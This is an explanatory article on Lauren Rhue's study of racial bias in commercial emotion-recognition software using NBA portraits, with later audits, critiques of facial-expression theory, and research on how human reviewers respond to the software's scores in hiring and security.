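# Lauren Rhue's public writing on racial bias in emotion-reading software

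## How emotion-reading software works and what was known about its bias by 2019

In January 2019, Lauren Rhue, an information systems scholar, published "Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test" in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research for general readers. The article is about emotion recognition software, also called emotion AI, which gives a picture of a face numerical scores for emotions such as happiness or anger. Rhue argued that this software assigns more negative emotions to Black men's faces than to white men's, even when the men are smiling. She warned that wider use of the software could build an existing stereotype into everyday decisions.

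The Next Web, a technology news site, republished the piece under Rhue's name on 16 January, so the original dates from the first half of the month. Her evidence came from *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018), an eleven-page working paper she had posted on 6 December 2018 to SSRN, an online archive where scholars share research before journals review it. She compared the scores that two commercial services gave to portraits of professional basketball players.

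At the time, Rhue was an assistant professor at Wake Forest University's business school in North Carolina, where she had taught since 2014. In August 2019 she moved to the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the University of Maryland. The publications Rhue lists from before the face study are mostly about online platforms, including several on how race affects who gets money from crowdfunding sites. She came to the subject from research on discrimination in markets, with no background in computer vision or the psychology of emotion.

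Rhue's article calls the software "facial recognition". Strictly, facial recognition identifies whose face is in a picture, while facial analysis scores its expression. Biometric Update's *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition* made this distinction in a complaint about coverage of her work. The confusion is understandable because technology companies often sell the two functions together.

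### From labelled pictures to a score

Developers begin with a list of emotions. Most research in the field sorts faces into a few separate classes, according to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025): happy, sad, angry, surprised, afraid, disgusted, contemptuous or neutral. The developers then gather pictures of faces, and people give each picture one of these names as its training label. A large collection can combine thousands or even billions of these human judgments, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. Most companies keep their systems private, so researchers at Georgia Tech (2025) had to build a typical one themselves to let the public try it. They used a set of labelled faces that several other systems had also been trained on.

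The next component is the model, usually a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. It can often already find landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the mouth. For each picture, it produces a score for every emotion on the list. The training procedure compares those scores with the human label and adjusts the values slightly so that the labelled emotion would score higher next time. After many rounds, the network can reproduce the labels fairly well, including on pictures outside the collection. Engineers call this supervised learning, and *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) still ranks it as the most widely adopted approach.

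Some systems measure muscle movements before naming an emotion. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which accompanies an art installation about emotion AI, describes three layers: a list of emotions, a code for muscle movements, and a model that turns movements into an emotion name with a confidence score. In that code, a raised cheek is unit 6 and a pulled-up lip corner is unit 12. Software that measures both may report "happy", which the paper calls "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion".

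Given a new face, the software returns a score for each emotion. In 2005, a program scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry (Northeastern Global News, *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, 2026). These scores add up to 100%, as they do in many such systems, so the score for anger can rise only if the score for another emotion falls.

A score of "83% happy" is a prediction of how people would label a face, rather than a measure of how happy the person is. Suppose a training collection holds 100 pictures that closely resemble a new face, and people labelled 60 of them happy, 30 neutral and 10 angry. A model that reproduces the labels as well as possible will score the new face at about 60% happy, 30% neutral and 10% angry. The calculation uses the pictures and their labels, but no information about what the people pictured felt.

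The labelers' prejudice can also affect the model. If they label a Black face "angry" more readily than a white face with the same expression, a model that reproduces their labels will do the same, and will score better on the usual accuracy test as a result. Rhue told Scientific American that biased labels were the likely source of the gap she had found. Her guess is reasonable, but outsiders cannot inspect either company's training pictures, and neither company answered the magazine's questions.

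Published accuracy figures need the same care. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* cites a best result of 96.8%, for models that developers train and test on clear-cut, textbook expressions. Such a figure normally measures how often the software matches the labels on the pictures. The computer scientist Jonathan Gratch observed in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Amazon's A.I. Emotion-Recognition Software Confuses Expressions for Feelings* (2019) that people will consistently rate a smiling picture as happy. That consistency makes the labels easy to learn, but the smiling person may not be happy. A few companies do check their results against people's feelings. Zenus, a Texas firm that scans crowds at trade shows, said its tests included asking people how they had felt when the camera caught them.

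### Ekman's theory and Barrett's objection

The gap between the emotion software assigns to a face and what the person feels would hardly matter if each emotion had its own expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose work underlies many products, held something close to this view. He and Wallace Friesen proposed that a handful of basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and, later, contempt) each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere understand. Their best-known evidence came from the Fore, an Indigenous group in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Ekman and Friesen showed Fore volunteers photographs of posed expressions, while a translator gave short descriptions such as a person looking at something that smells bad. The volunteers' answers were virtually identical to those from Japan, Brazil and the United States.

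The Fore experiment tested whether people match the same faces to the same emotions. Even if they do, that does not establish that people who feel disgust make the disgusted face.

Ekman and Friesen also produced the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into muscle movements that a trained observer can check. It is much less controversial than the theory. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a 2026 review, treats the coding as objective and the assignment of an emotion to the movements as a further step whose validity is unsettled. Emotion AI needs both steps. Kate Crawford, who studies the social consequences of AI, told Scientific American that engineers are attached to Ekman's ideas because a classifier can handle a short, fixed list of emotions. Ekman, who helped develop early versions of the technology, came to see it as a serious threat to privacy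 and wanted it heavily regulated.

The main challenge to the theory came in 2019, about half a year after Rhue's article, when the Northeastern University psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The Association for Psychological Science had commissioned the review and picked authors from rival camps in emotion research. The five spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies and, somewhat to Barrett's surprise, agreed that there is little good evidence that facial movements reliably reveal a person's emotions. Barrett said that software may well detect a scowl, but that a scowl is not the same thing as anger.

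People make the expected face only about 20 to 30 percent of the time they feel an emotion, Barrett said in Northeastern Global News' *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20 billion industry*. They also make the same face for other reasons, such as concentration.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how the problems combine. Suppose a camera captures a face at 1,000 different moments, and the person is angry in 50 of them. At 30 percent, the upper end of Barrett's range, the person scowls in 15 of those 50 moments. Suppose people also scowl in just 4 percent of the other 950, because they are thinking hard or the sun is in their eyes. That adds 38 scowls. A program that spotted every scowl and reported anger each time would be wrong about 38 of the 53 faces it flagged, and it would miss 35 of the 50 angry ones. A better camera or a larger network would not help, because the program already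 detects scowls without error.

Barrett and colleagues later found the same loose link between emotion and expression in professional actors, who had every reason to make their expressions easy to read. *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, in Northeastern Global News, reported that an actor portraying anger might scowl, frown or even laugh. Barrett has kept her view since. The November 2026 article that begins with the Mona Lisa presents her case that machine learning has not resolved the century-old dispute over how to classify emotions, and that what a face means depends partly on context.

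Faces do carry some information about inner states, which Barrett's position allows. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes an experiment in which participants watched videos chosen to produce disgust, joy, fear, sexual arousal or no particular emotion, while ordinary, infrared and thermal cameras recorded their faces. A model identified the type of video 43.6% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But it was still wrong more often than right, and it had data on blood flow and skin temperature that a company photograph does not contain. Newer AI models are also better at labelling emotion. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text exceed the level of agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotion. That result also measures agreement about labels, so Barrett's objection still applies.

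Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, defends the software on more modest grounds. She used a modified version of Microsoft's expression software in robots that teach social behaviour to children with autism. When the robot detects an "angry" face, it changes its movements to calm the situation. Howard granted that the stock expressions do not always mean the same thing, but told Scientific American that people are similar enough for the software to be "more than random right", which is enough for her purpose.

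Howard and Barrett disagree less than they first appear to. Barrett accepts that better-than-random readings can be informative when a system averages over a large crowd, but she worries about judgments of individuals. Much of their disagreement is about how much harm a mistake does. A robot that soothes a child who was not angry has done little harm, whereas a wrong reading of a job applicant or a traveller can matter a good deal. Howard's defence also concerns average accuracy. Software can be more accurate than guessing overall and still make more errors, or more damaging ones, for one group of people, which is the possibility Rhue set out to test.

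### Three earlier failures

Rhue pointed out that face software had shown racial bias before, and gave three brief examples. The first was Google's software labelling Black people as gorillas. Jacky Alciné, a software developer, made this public on Twitter in June 2015, after Google Photos had given that label to pictures of him and a friend. Google apologised and stopped the program from using the label.

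The second example was cameras that identified Asian faces as blinking. Joz Wang, a Taiwanese American blogger, wrote in 2009 that her family's new Nikon kept displaying a message asking whether someone had blinked when everyone's eyes were open.

The third had systematic research behind it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries through three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. This was an audit, in which outsiders test a finished system by feeding it chosen pictures and comparing the results. Two of the programs came from Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Rhue tested the emotion scores of the same two companies. Buolamwini and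 Deborah Raji released a further analysis of commercial tools on 25 January 2019, according to the MIT Center for Civic Media (2019), just after Rhue's article appeared.

In all three cases the right answer was known. Alciné is a man, Wang's eyes were open, and Buolamwini and Gebru had a recorded gender for each politician. With such a record, an auditor can compare error rates between groups, and a company can tell when it has fixed the problem. The same comparison can be made roughly for smiles. In 2020 Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues judged that 86 percent of the men and 91 percent of the women were smiling in portraits of members of the US Congress. Google's software, as Scientific American reports, gave the "smile" label to more than 90 percent of the women and under 25 percent of the men. The researchers acknowledged that many expressions were borderline, but that could hardly explain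 such a large gap.

Rhue studied the emotions that software assigns to faces. Nobody had recorded what the basketball players in her photographs felt when they posed, and on Barrett's account their faces would not reveal it. Rhue therefore had no correct answers from which to calculate an error rate for Black or white players. She could only compare players from the two groups whom the software rated as smiling about equally and check whether their scores for anger and contempt still differed.

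## What Rhue's test of 400 basketball portraits found and what it can show

Rhue needed photographs of Black and white people who were alike in as many other ways as possible. She chose 400 official portraits of National Basketball Association players from the 2016–17 season. The players are all men, close in age and similarly dressed, and they look into the camera of a professional photographer. She ran the portraits through Face++ and through Face API, Microsoft's face analysis service.

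In her article in The Conversation, Rhue illustrates the result with two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ scored how much each was smiling on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores were almost the same, at 48.7 for Collison and 48.1 for Hayward. But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

Collison's anger score was about 200 times Hayward's, which shows how extreme the software's score for a single portrait could be. The usual gap was much smaller. Across all the portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average. Face API scored Black players as three times as contemptuous as white players on average.

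Rhue's article gives these averages only as ratios, so three times as much contempt could mean 30% against 10%, or 0.3% against 0.1%. The small figures are more plausible for Microsoft. Rhue wrote that Face API gave Collison only "a small amount of contempt". *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services* (Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2020), which reports a later test of Microsoft's software, includes the full scores for four neutral faces, and contempt ranged from 0 to 0.8%. Tripling a score that small would rarely change which emotion scores highest.

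### Matching players by their smiles

Comparing average anger scores could mislead, because even unbiased software would score the white players lower if they smiled more broadly in their portraits. Rhue therefore matched players on their smile scores. Her paper's keywords include "coarsened exact matching", a method in which the researcher sorts people into bands and compares the groups within each band.

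The table below shows how this works for two imaginary services, A and B. All the numbers are invented, including the number of players at each level of smiling. Each score is an average for a negative emotion, out of 100.

| Smile (invented data) | Black players | White players | Service A: Black / white | Service B: Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 50 | 20 | 12 / 6 | 9 / 3 |
| Partial | 30 | 30 | 8 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
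| Broad | 20 | 50 | 4 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Without matching, Service A's average is 9.2 for Black players and 3.4 for white players, a gap of 5.8 points. Part of that gap arises because a larger share of white players smile broadly. To remove that part, the researcher recalculates the white average as if white players had the same mix of smiles as Black players: 50% slight, 30% partial and 20% broad. The white average rises to 4.6, and the gap shrinks to 4.6 points. Differences in smiling, at least as the bands measure them, cannot explain the remaining gap.

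The same calculation for Service B leaves a gap of 3.3 points. Players of both races who smile broadly get the same score, so the whole gap comes from players with slight or partial smiles.

Rhue found one real service of each kind. Face++ behaved like Service A and scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. Face API behaved like Service B, with a gap only when the expression was ambiguous. Rhue remarked that Black people may need to exaggerate their smiles to avoid negative readings. A broad enough smile would close the gap in Face API but not in Face++, where a white man with the same smile would still get a lower anger score.

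### Where the article departs from the study

Rhue wrote in the article that both services gave Black players more negative scores "no matter how much they smiled". This is true of Face++, but according to the abstract of her own paper, Microsoft's gap disappears as the smile widens. She again described Microsoft's gap as disappearing when her business school summarised the work in Smith Brain Trust's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022), so the abstract is more reliable than the article on this point. The slip may have happened because a gap can survive matching on average without appearing at every level of smiling, as with the invented Service B.

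The article is also inconsistent about the emotion. Rhue correctly reports that the average gap for Microsoft's Face API was in contempt, but a few paragraphs later she describes it as scoring ambiguous Black faces as "angrier". According to her abstract, it registered contempt instead of anger. This slightly weakens her conclusion that the software links Black men with emotions associated with threatening behaviour. In the abstract, she lists doubt and anger as the emotions that crowd-scanning companies treat as signs of a threat. Contempt is not on that list, so her argument rests mostly on the Face++ results.

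Rhue's account of the two players' happiness scores from Microsoft contains a smaller inconsistency. She wrote that Microsoft's software rated Collison less happy than Hayward, "with 98 and 93 percent happiness scores, respectively", but that order gives Collison the higher score. She presumably meant 93 for Collison and 98 for Hayward.

### What the portraits leave open

Nobody knows what the players felt, so calling the difference in scores a bias assumes that Black and white players with the same smile score had, on average, the same expression. That is plausible for several hundred routine portraits, but the study did not establish it. Matching players on smiles does not account for other differences in expression, such as a lowered brow, which is part of the textbook angry face.

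The smile scores also came from Face++, so they may have been biased too. If Face++ underrated Black men's smiles, a Black player with a score of 48 would be smiling more than a white player with the same score, and the true bias would be larger than Rhue measured. If it overrated Black men's smiles, some of the anger gap would reflect a real difference between the faces. Such an error is a real possibility, since Google's software applied its smile label very differently to men and women in Schwemmer's study of politicians. Human ratings of the 400 smiles would have helped show whether Face++ misjudged them.

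Neither the article nor the abstract gives the number of players in each group or a margin of error for the averages. Most NBA players are Black, so the white group was almost certainly much smaller, and a few unusual portraits could have moved its average noticeably.

The portraits' uniformity makes them easy to compare but also limits how far the result generalizes. They are all posed pictures of male professional athletes, and Rhue compared only two racial groups. The gap could be smaller or larger when the software analyzes a job applicant talking on a webcam, where the face moves and the light is worse.

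The results also describe the services as they were in 2018. Microsoft closed its emotion feature to new customers in June 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*. Outsiders can therefore no longer repeat the Microsoft half of the test. Rhue last revised the paper on SSRN in December 2018, and her business school still called it a working paper in 2022. Because it had not gone through a journal's review, other researchers' tests matter more.

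### Other audits

The closest comparison to Rhue's test is an audit by Kyriakou and colleagues of services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They used the Chicago Face Database, for which psychologists photographed people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. Everyone posed a neutral face, and some also posed anger, fear and happiness. The auditors therefore knew which expression each person was trying to make, information Rhue did not have for the basketball portraits.

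When men posed anger, Amazon's service gave Black men an average anger score of 58 out of 100 and white men 39. Microsoft's averages were 42% and 18%. These gaps are in the same direction as the one Rhue found, but because the men were posing anger, the higher scores were more accurate. The disparity could also be described as the software scoring anger too low in white men.

The happy faces are more relevant to Rhue's claim about smiling. Amazon's software gave smiling Black women a higher average anger score than smiling white women, though both averages were tiny (2.3 and 0.8 out of 100). It showed no significant gap between smiling Black and white men. Microsoft's showed no meaningful gap on happy faces, which matches Rhue's abstract but contradicts her article.

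Microsoft's software showed no gap on neutral faces either. This does not necessarily contradict Rhue's finding about ambiguous expressions, because Kyriakou and colleagues list comparisons for anger, happiness and sadness, but not for contempt, the emotion in which Rhue found Microsoft's gap. A neutral face is also different from a half-smile. Google's service showed no significant racial differences, so the problem is not common to every commercial product.

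In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested a different commercial product, FaceReader, on white and East Asian faces. They used only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters had agreed about the emotion. FaceReader identified the emotion correctly for 99.6% of the white faces and 89% of the East Asian ones, even with its East Asian setting on. Most errors involved anger and sadness. For happy faces, it was correct on 100% of the white faces and about 96% of the East Asian ones. The study included no Black faces, so it supports Rhue only on the general point that a commercial product can read negative emotions differently across races.

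In July 2025, Khan and Stinson published the broadest test of smiling faces, *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They described Rhue's audit as small and limited to two racial labels, and set out to cover more groups. Their abstract mentions three models, but they report results for only two, both built by researchers. One was trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, two large public collections of labelled faces. Khan and Stinson ran both models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 pictures in which human annotators had sorted people into seven racial groups by appearance.

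They then sampled 2,650 predictions, aiming for 50 pictures for each combination of race and predicted emotion. They checked whether the person in each picture had a neutral face or was smiling, which they defined as having raised lip corners and parted lips. Finally, they counted how many of the faces that the models had labeled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust) were smiling or neutral.

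| Group, as annotators saw it | Smiling, among faces given a negative emotion | Neutral, among faces given a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The difference from white faces was statistically significant for smiling Black, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, but not for smiling Latino or Middle Eastern faces. Among neutral faces, it was significant for all six groups, and the figure for Middle Eastern faces was 51.4%.

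Adding the two columns shows that about 84% of the Black faces the models marked as negative were smiling or neutral, compared with 56% of the white faces. The models' negative labels were unreliable for both groups, but much more so for Black people. The gap between Black and white faces was about twice as large for neutral faces as for smiling ones, which resembles the pattern Rhue reported for Face API.

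The 33% is the share of Black faces with a negative label that were smiling, not the share of smiling Black faces that got a negative label. It depends partly on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a model wrongly gives a negative emotion to 5% of smiling faces and rightly gives one to half of frowning faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 800 smiling and 200 frowning people, 40 of the 140 negative labels, or 29%, would go to smilers. In a group of 600 smiling and 400 frowning people, the share would be 30 out of 230, or 13%. Khan and Stinson's significance test assumes that an unbiased model would produce equal shares, which may not be true if the groups smiled at different rates.

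Even so, their audit strengthens Rhue's case where it was weakest, because people judged the smiles, the pictures included women and were not all formal portraits, and the pattern extended beyond Black faces. But it cannot show that Face++ or any other commercial service produces the same pattern now, because companies train their models on different pictures and may correct the scores afterwards.

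### Whether people make the same mistake

Rhue concluded that the software "reflects the same biases that people have". Her study had no human raters, so she inferred this from other research. She cited findings that people see Black men as more physically threatening than white men of the same size, and that Black professionals must show more positive emotion to get equal performance evaluations. Neither finding is about how people read anger in a photograph.

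Research on that narrower question is mixed. *Masking our emotions* (Li, Rawal and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people wrongly saw anger more often in Black children's faces than in white children's. The team expected a similar result for adults. They showed 116 participants photographs of Black and white actors posing six emotions or a neutral face, each for one second, and asked them to name the emotion. Half the pictures had a medical mask added.

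With unmasked faces, participants instead wrongly chose "anger" more often for white actors (240 times) than for Black actors (159 times). They saw anger in an unmasked happy face only 0.32% of the time for Black actors and 0.22% for white actors. They recognised posed anger less often in Black actors than in white actors, but rated it as more intense. Software that copied these participants' judgments would not rate Collison as angry.

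Kyriakou and colleagues also showed their posed photographs to paid online workers in the United States and India. The American workers recognised anger in 67% of both the angry Black men and the angry white men, a more even result than Amazon's or Microsoft's software produced on the same pictures. The researchers cautioned that the crowdwork platform had screened out inaccurate workers, which may have hidden some human bias.

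Both experiments used clear, posed expressions, which leave little room for prejudice to affect interpretation. Kyriakou and colleagues cite earlier psychological work in which people tended to see hostility in ambiguous Black faces. That tendency would fit Face API's pattern well, but it fits Face++'s less well because Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when they smiled broadly.

Another of Rhue's experiments complicates her claim. For *Beauty's in the AI of the Beholder* (2019), she had Face++ rate the beauty of 26 Miss America contestants and found that its scores were biased by skin tone. She predicted that people would show a similar bias, but participants who had not seen the software's scores did not. This experiment tested ratings of beauty rather than anger, but it used the same company's software.

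### The training-label explanation

Rhue's audit only compared pictures with the software's scores for them, so it could not test the explanation she later gave Scientific American, that the training labels were biased. The human studies do not rule out this explanation, because the people who labelled the companies' pictures may have been less careful than participants in a psychology experiment and probably saw many more ambiguous faces.

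There is some evidence that labels can carry this sort of prejudice, but it concerns gender rather than race. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) cites psychological studies in which observers saw women's faces as happier than men's even when their smiles were equally strong. The paper's hypothesis is that non-expert labelers have introduced the same bias into many collections of faces. A similar bias linking race and anger would produce Rhue's result.

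A rival explanation is that the training pictures contained too few Black faces. A model trained mostly on white faces may mistake an unfamiliar face shape or the way light falls on dark skin for part of an expression, even if every label is fair. When Khan and Stinson sampled the two collections used to train their models, only 4% of the pictures showed people with the darkest skin tones. They wanted to check whether the labels for those faces reflected prejudice, but there were too few to tell.

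In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) directly tested the effect of racial mix by training models on different collections of faces. In smaller collections of posed faces, moving towards racial balance without changing any labels made the models both fairer and more accurate. Their F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, rose by 27.2 points.

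The pictures might also be skewed, for instance if websites showed Black people looking angry more often than white people. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) looked for this kind of skew in nearly 80,000 faces from a huge collection of web images. They found a clear association between men and anger, but described the links between race and emotion as "subtle and model-dependent". This is weak evidence about Rhue's two services because the collection is newer than her study, and the researchers judged expressions with emotion recognition software, so any racial bias in that software would affect their result.

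In the beauty paper, Rhue described the difficulty with scoring subjective qualities as the question "is the model biased or are the data biased?" Megvii could answer it for Face++ by having new people relabel the same training pictures and then retraining the model. If the anger gap disappeared, the old labels had caused it. If it remained, the company could add more Black faces and retrain the model again.

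## Rhue's warnings about hiring and security, and whether human reviewers can correct the scores

An inflated anger score does not harm a professional basketball player, but Rhue's article in The Conversation warned about other people whose faces the same kind of software might score, including job applicants and people in crowds. The abstract of Rhue's 2018 study describes both uses. Some employers had candidates answer set questions in a recorded video and used software to analyse their faces. Other companies were developing software to scan crowds for threats and treated anger as one of the signs.

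Her point that Black people may need to exaggerate their smiles was also a warning about how the software might pressure people to behave. She repeated it in 2022, telling Smith Brain Trust that a Black sales associate might need "huge smiles" and exaggerated friendliness just to come across as pleasant. The research behind that remark is about how people judge Black workers. Software with the same bias would put the same pressure on them even when nobody is watching, such as in an interview recorded alone at a webcam.

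Her last warning was that this technology is "often invisible to the people most affected by its decisions". People who do not know that a camera is scoring their faces cannot decide to smile more, and applicants who are not shown their scores have no way to challenge them after a rejection.

### From a gap in scores to a gap in outcomes

Rhue compared scores and did not study actual hiring or security decisions. The harm from a gap in scores depends largely on where the software's user sets the cut-off.

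Suppose a program gives every face a friendliness score. White people average 60, and Black people who behave the same way average 55. In both groups the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people fall within 10 points of their group's average. The table shows what happens under three rules.

| Rule (invented data) | White people affected | Black people affected | Ratio |
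|---|---|---|---|
| Reject applicants scoring below 55 | 30.9% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Reject applicants scoring below 45 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| Stop people in a crowd scoring below 30 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

The five-point gap is the same in every row, but the ratio of Black to white people flagged grows as the rule flags fewer people. In a crowd of 10,000 white and 10,000 Black people, guards using the last rule would stop about 13 white people and 62 Black people. That makes security the more worrying of Rhue's two examples, since a threat detector is useful only if it flags very few people.

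The four-fifths rule, a common American check for disparate impact, can miss such a gap. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, explains in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) that under this rule a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. With the cut-off at 45, 84.1% of Black applicants and 93.3% of white applicants get through. The first figure is 90% of the second, so the employer passes the check while rejecting Black applicants 2.4 times as often as white applicants. With the same software and a cut-off of 55, the employer fails the check.

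### What Rhue asked for

Rhue ended her article by asking for "some societal accountability". She did not say who should be accountable to whom or how large a gap in scores would be acceptable, and she named no law or regulator. She came closest to setting a standard when she wrote that the problem will last until the software "assesses black and white faces similarly". Similar scores would be fairer but could still be wrong, since a program that mistook concentration for anger equally often in both groups would meet that standard.

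Rhue later went further, telling Scientific American that people were tempted to hand some of their thinking over to these systems, and that using them to call someone's demeanour threatening was "a dangerous area". Judging someone to be a threat adds another guess to the one Barrett criticised, because the user must also infer from anger that the person intends harm.

In 2022 the Baltimore Sun profiled Rhue in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished as *US professor wants to expose the hidden bias in AI*. By then she had also tested Amazon's service and described the racial disparities across the three services as "really stark". She asked whether anyone needs to analyse faces this way at all, a more basic objection than the one in her 2019 article. She also said every use of AI needs human intervention to reduce bias.

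Rhue does not oppose prediction in general. In her research on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, predictive models increased recommendations of Black creators' projects. Researchers can check a Kickstarter forecast because the site records whether a project reaches its funding goal, but nobody can check a portrait's anger score that way.

### Can a human reviewer correct the score?

Companies that sell scoring software often say that a person makes the final decision. HireVue, in its 2026 guide for employers, calls its scores "inputs" and leaves the final decision to the recruiter. This protects applicants only if recruiters notice bad scores and don't follow them. Rhue has run two experiments testing whether people do this.

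Rhue (2019), in *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, paid online workers to rate the beauty of the 26 Miss America contestants and guess their ages. Some saw only the picture, while others also saw the score from Face++. For age, a third condition added the software's average error. Each condition had 130 ratings, five per picture. Beauty has no correct answer from which to calculate an error, so Rhue could not test whether showing the error would help with the kind of judgment that worried her most.

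Face++ gave the contestants an average beauty score of 80.1 out of 100. People who had not seen its scores gave them an average of 70.5, and people who had seen them gave 73.9. Showing people the scores closed more than a third of the gap between their ratings and the software's. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect, in which people start from a number they are shown and adjust too little from it.

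Rhue then asked whether the software's bias also carried over to people's ratings. She placed each contestant on a six-step scale of skin tone. Face++'s beauty score fell by about 1.7 points for each darker step, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Ratings by people who had not seen the scores fell by 0.6 points per step, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ratings by people who had seen them fell by 3.2 points per step. Rhue concluded that for subjective judgments "bias is contagious".

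Her numbers suggest something odder than contagion. If people simply moved part of the way towards the software's score, their bias should have ended up between 0.6 and 1.7 points per step. It was nearly twice the software's own. Her regression results imply these average ratings at the two ends of the scale:

| Source of the rating | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 84 | 75 |
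| People who had not seen its score | 72 | 69 |
| People who had seen its score | 81 | 65 |

People who saw the score moved their ratings most of the way towards it for the lightest-skinned contestants but away from it for the darkest-skinned, although Face++ had rated those women higher than people did. Anchoring cannot explain the movement away from the score. People may have accepted a flattering score more readily for a light-skinned woman, in which case their own prejudice affected how they used the software. Or the size of the difference by skin tone may be partly chance, since there were only 26 faces. Either way, the people who saw the scores did not correct the bias.

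The age results were more reassuring. Face++ overestimated ages by 9.6 years on average. People guessing on their own overestimated by 8 years, and people who had seen the software's guess overestimated by 9. The effect of seeing the guess was too small to distinguish from chance. Rhue also reported that people guessed more accurately when told the software's average error, but the evidence for this is weak. In her simplest comparison, the improvement was about a quarter of a year, which could easily be due to chance. The larger figure she cites, 2.4 years, comes from a model with a second term that almost cancels it when Face++'s error is average.

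Rhue published her second experiment in *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, which appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024. Three commercial services and a group of human labellers named the emotions in two sets of face images, and she looked for mismatches between the expression on a face and the emotion assigned to it. The labellers also received the services' scores and measures of how fair those scores were.

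To correct a known bias, a labeller has to use the scores selectively. If a service inflates anger in Black faces, the labeller should discount its anger scores for those faces and rely on them more elsewhere. Rhue found no evidence that people did this. The effects of the information about fairness varied by emotion, and there was some sign that it made the labellers' own mismatches worse. The scores influenced people less when the emotion was easy to recognise. This is not very reassuring, because reviewers are least likely to need help with an obvious expression such as a broad smile, and Rhue had found Microsoft's racial gap in ambiguous faces.

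The three services also disagreed widely with one another. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which product the employer happened to buy.

These findings are in some tension with her call in the Baltimore Sun for human intervention. If she meant a recruiter looking over each score, her own experiments suggest it would achieve little. Human intervention makes more sense earlier, when people decide whether to use the software and for what. This fits her 2019 paper, in which she urged organisations to reduce bias in the systems themselves and to be careful about using AI for subjective qualities such as "cultural fit".

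### The argument that people are worse

Rhue's conference paper sets out the main opposing argument, which the economists Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker made in 2017. An employer that gives up a biased algorithm leaves its decisions to people, who may be even more biased. An algorithm should therefore be judged by whether it does better than whoever would otherwise make the decision.

HireVue uses the same argument to sell its product. Interviewers have personal preferences, and their judgments may vary with the time of day. Software applies one set of criteria to everyone. Its makers can also penalise differences between demographic groups during training, as HireVue says it does, and nobody can adjust a human interviewer in this way.

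This is a good argument for measuring bias in both people and software, and Rhue's Kickstarter research supports it. It is a much weaker argument for scoring faces. In both Rhue's beauty experiment and Kyriakou and colleagues' test of posed anger, people working without the software's scores were more even-handed than the software. Those people were rating photographs, though, and recruiters may well be more biased when they choose whom to hire. Even then, employers could use software that ignores the face, an approach HireVue itself eventually adopted.

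### What HireVue did with faces

HireVue was the most prominent company doing what Rhue described. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about it to the US Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company had said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that facial movements such as furrowed brows and smiles were linked to job performance in some customer-facing roles. Such a system need not name an emotion, so Rhue's findings about anger scores do not directly apply to it.

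Press accounts conflict about when HireVue stopped analyzing applicants' faces. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) presented the decision as new in January 2021, whereas SHRM dates it to March 2020. The company's announcement largely explains the difference. HireVue (2021) said on 12 January that it had removed visual analysis from "all of its new assessments" early in 2020, most of a year before the press heard about it.

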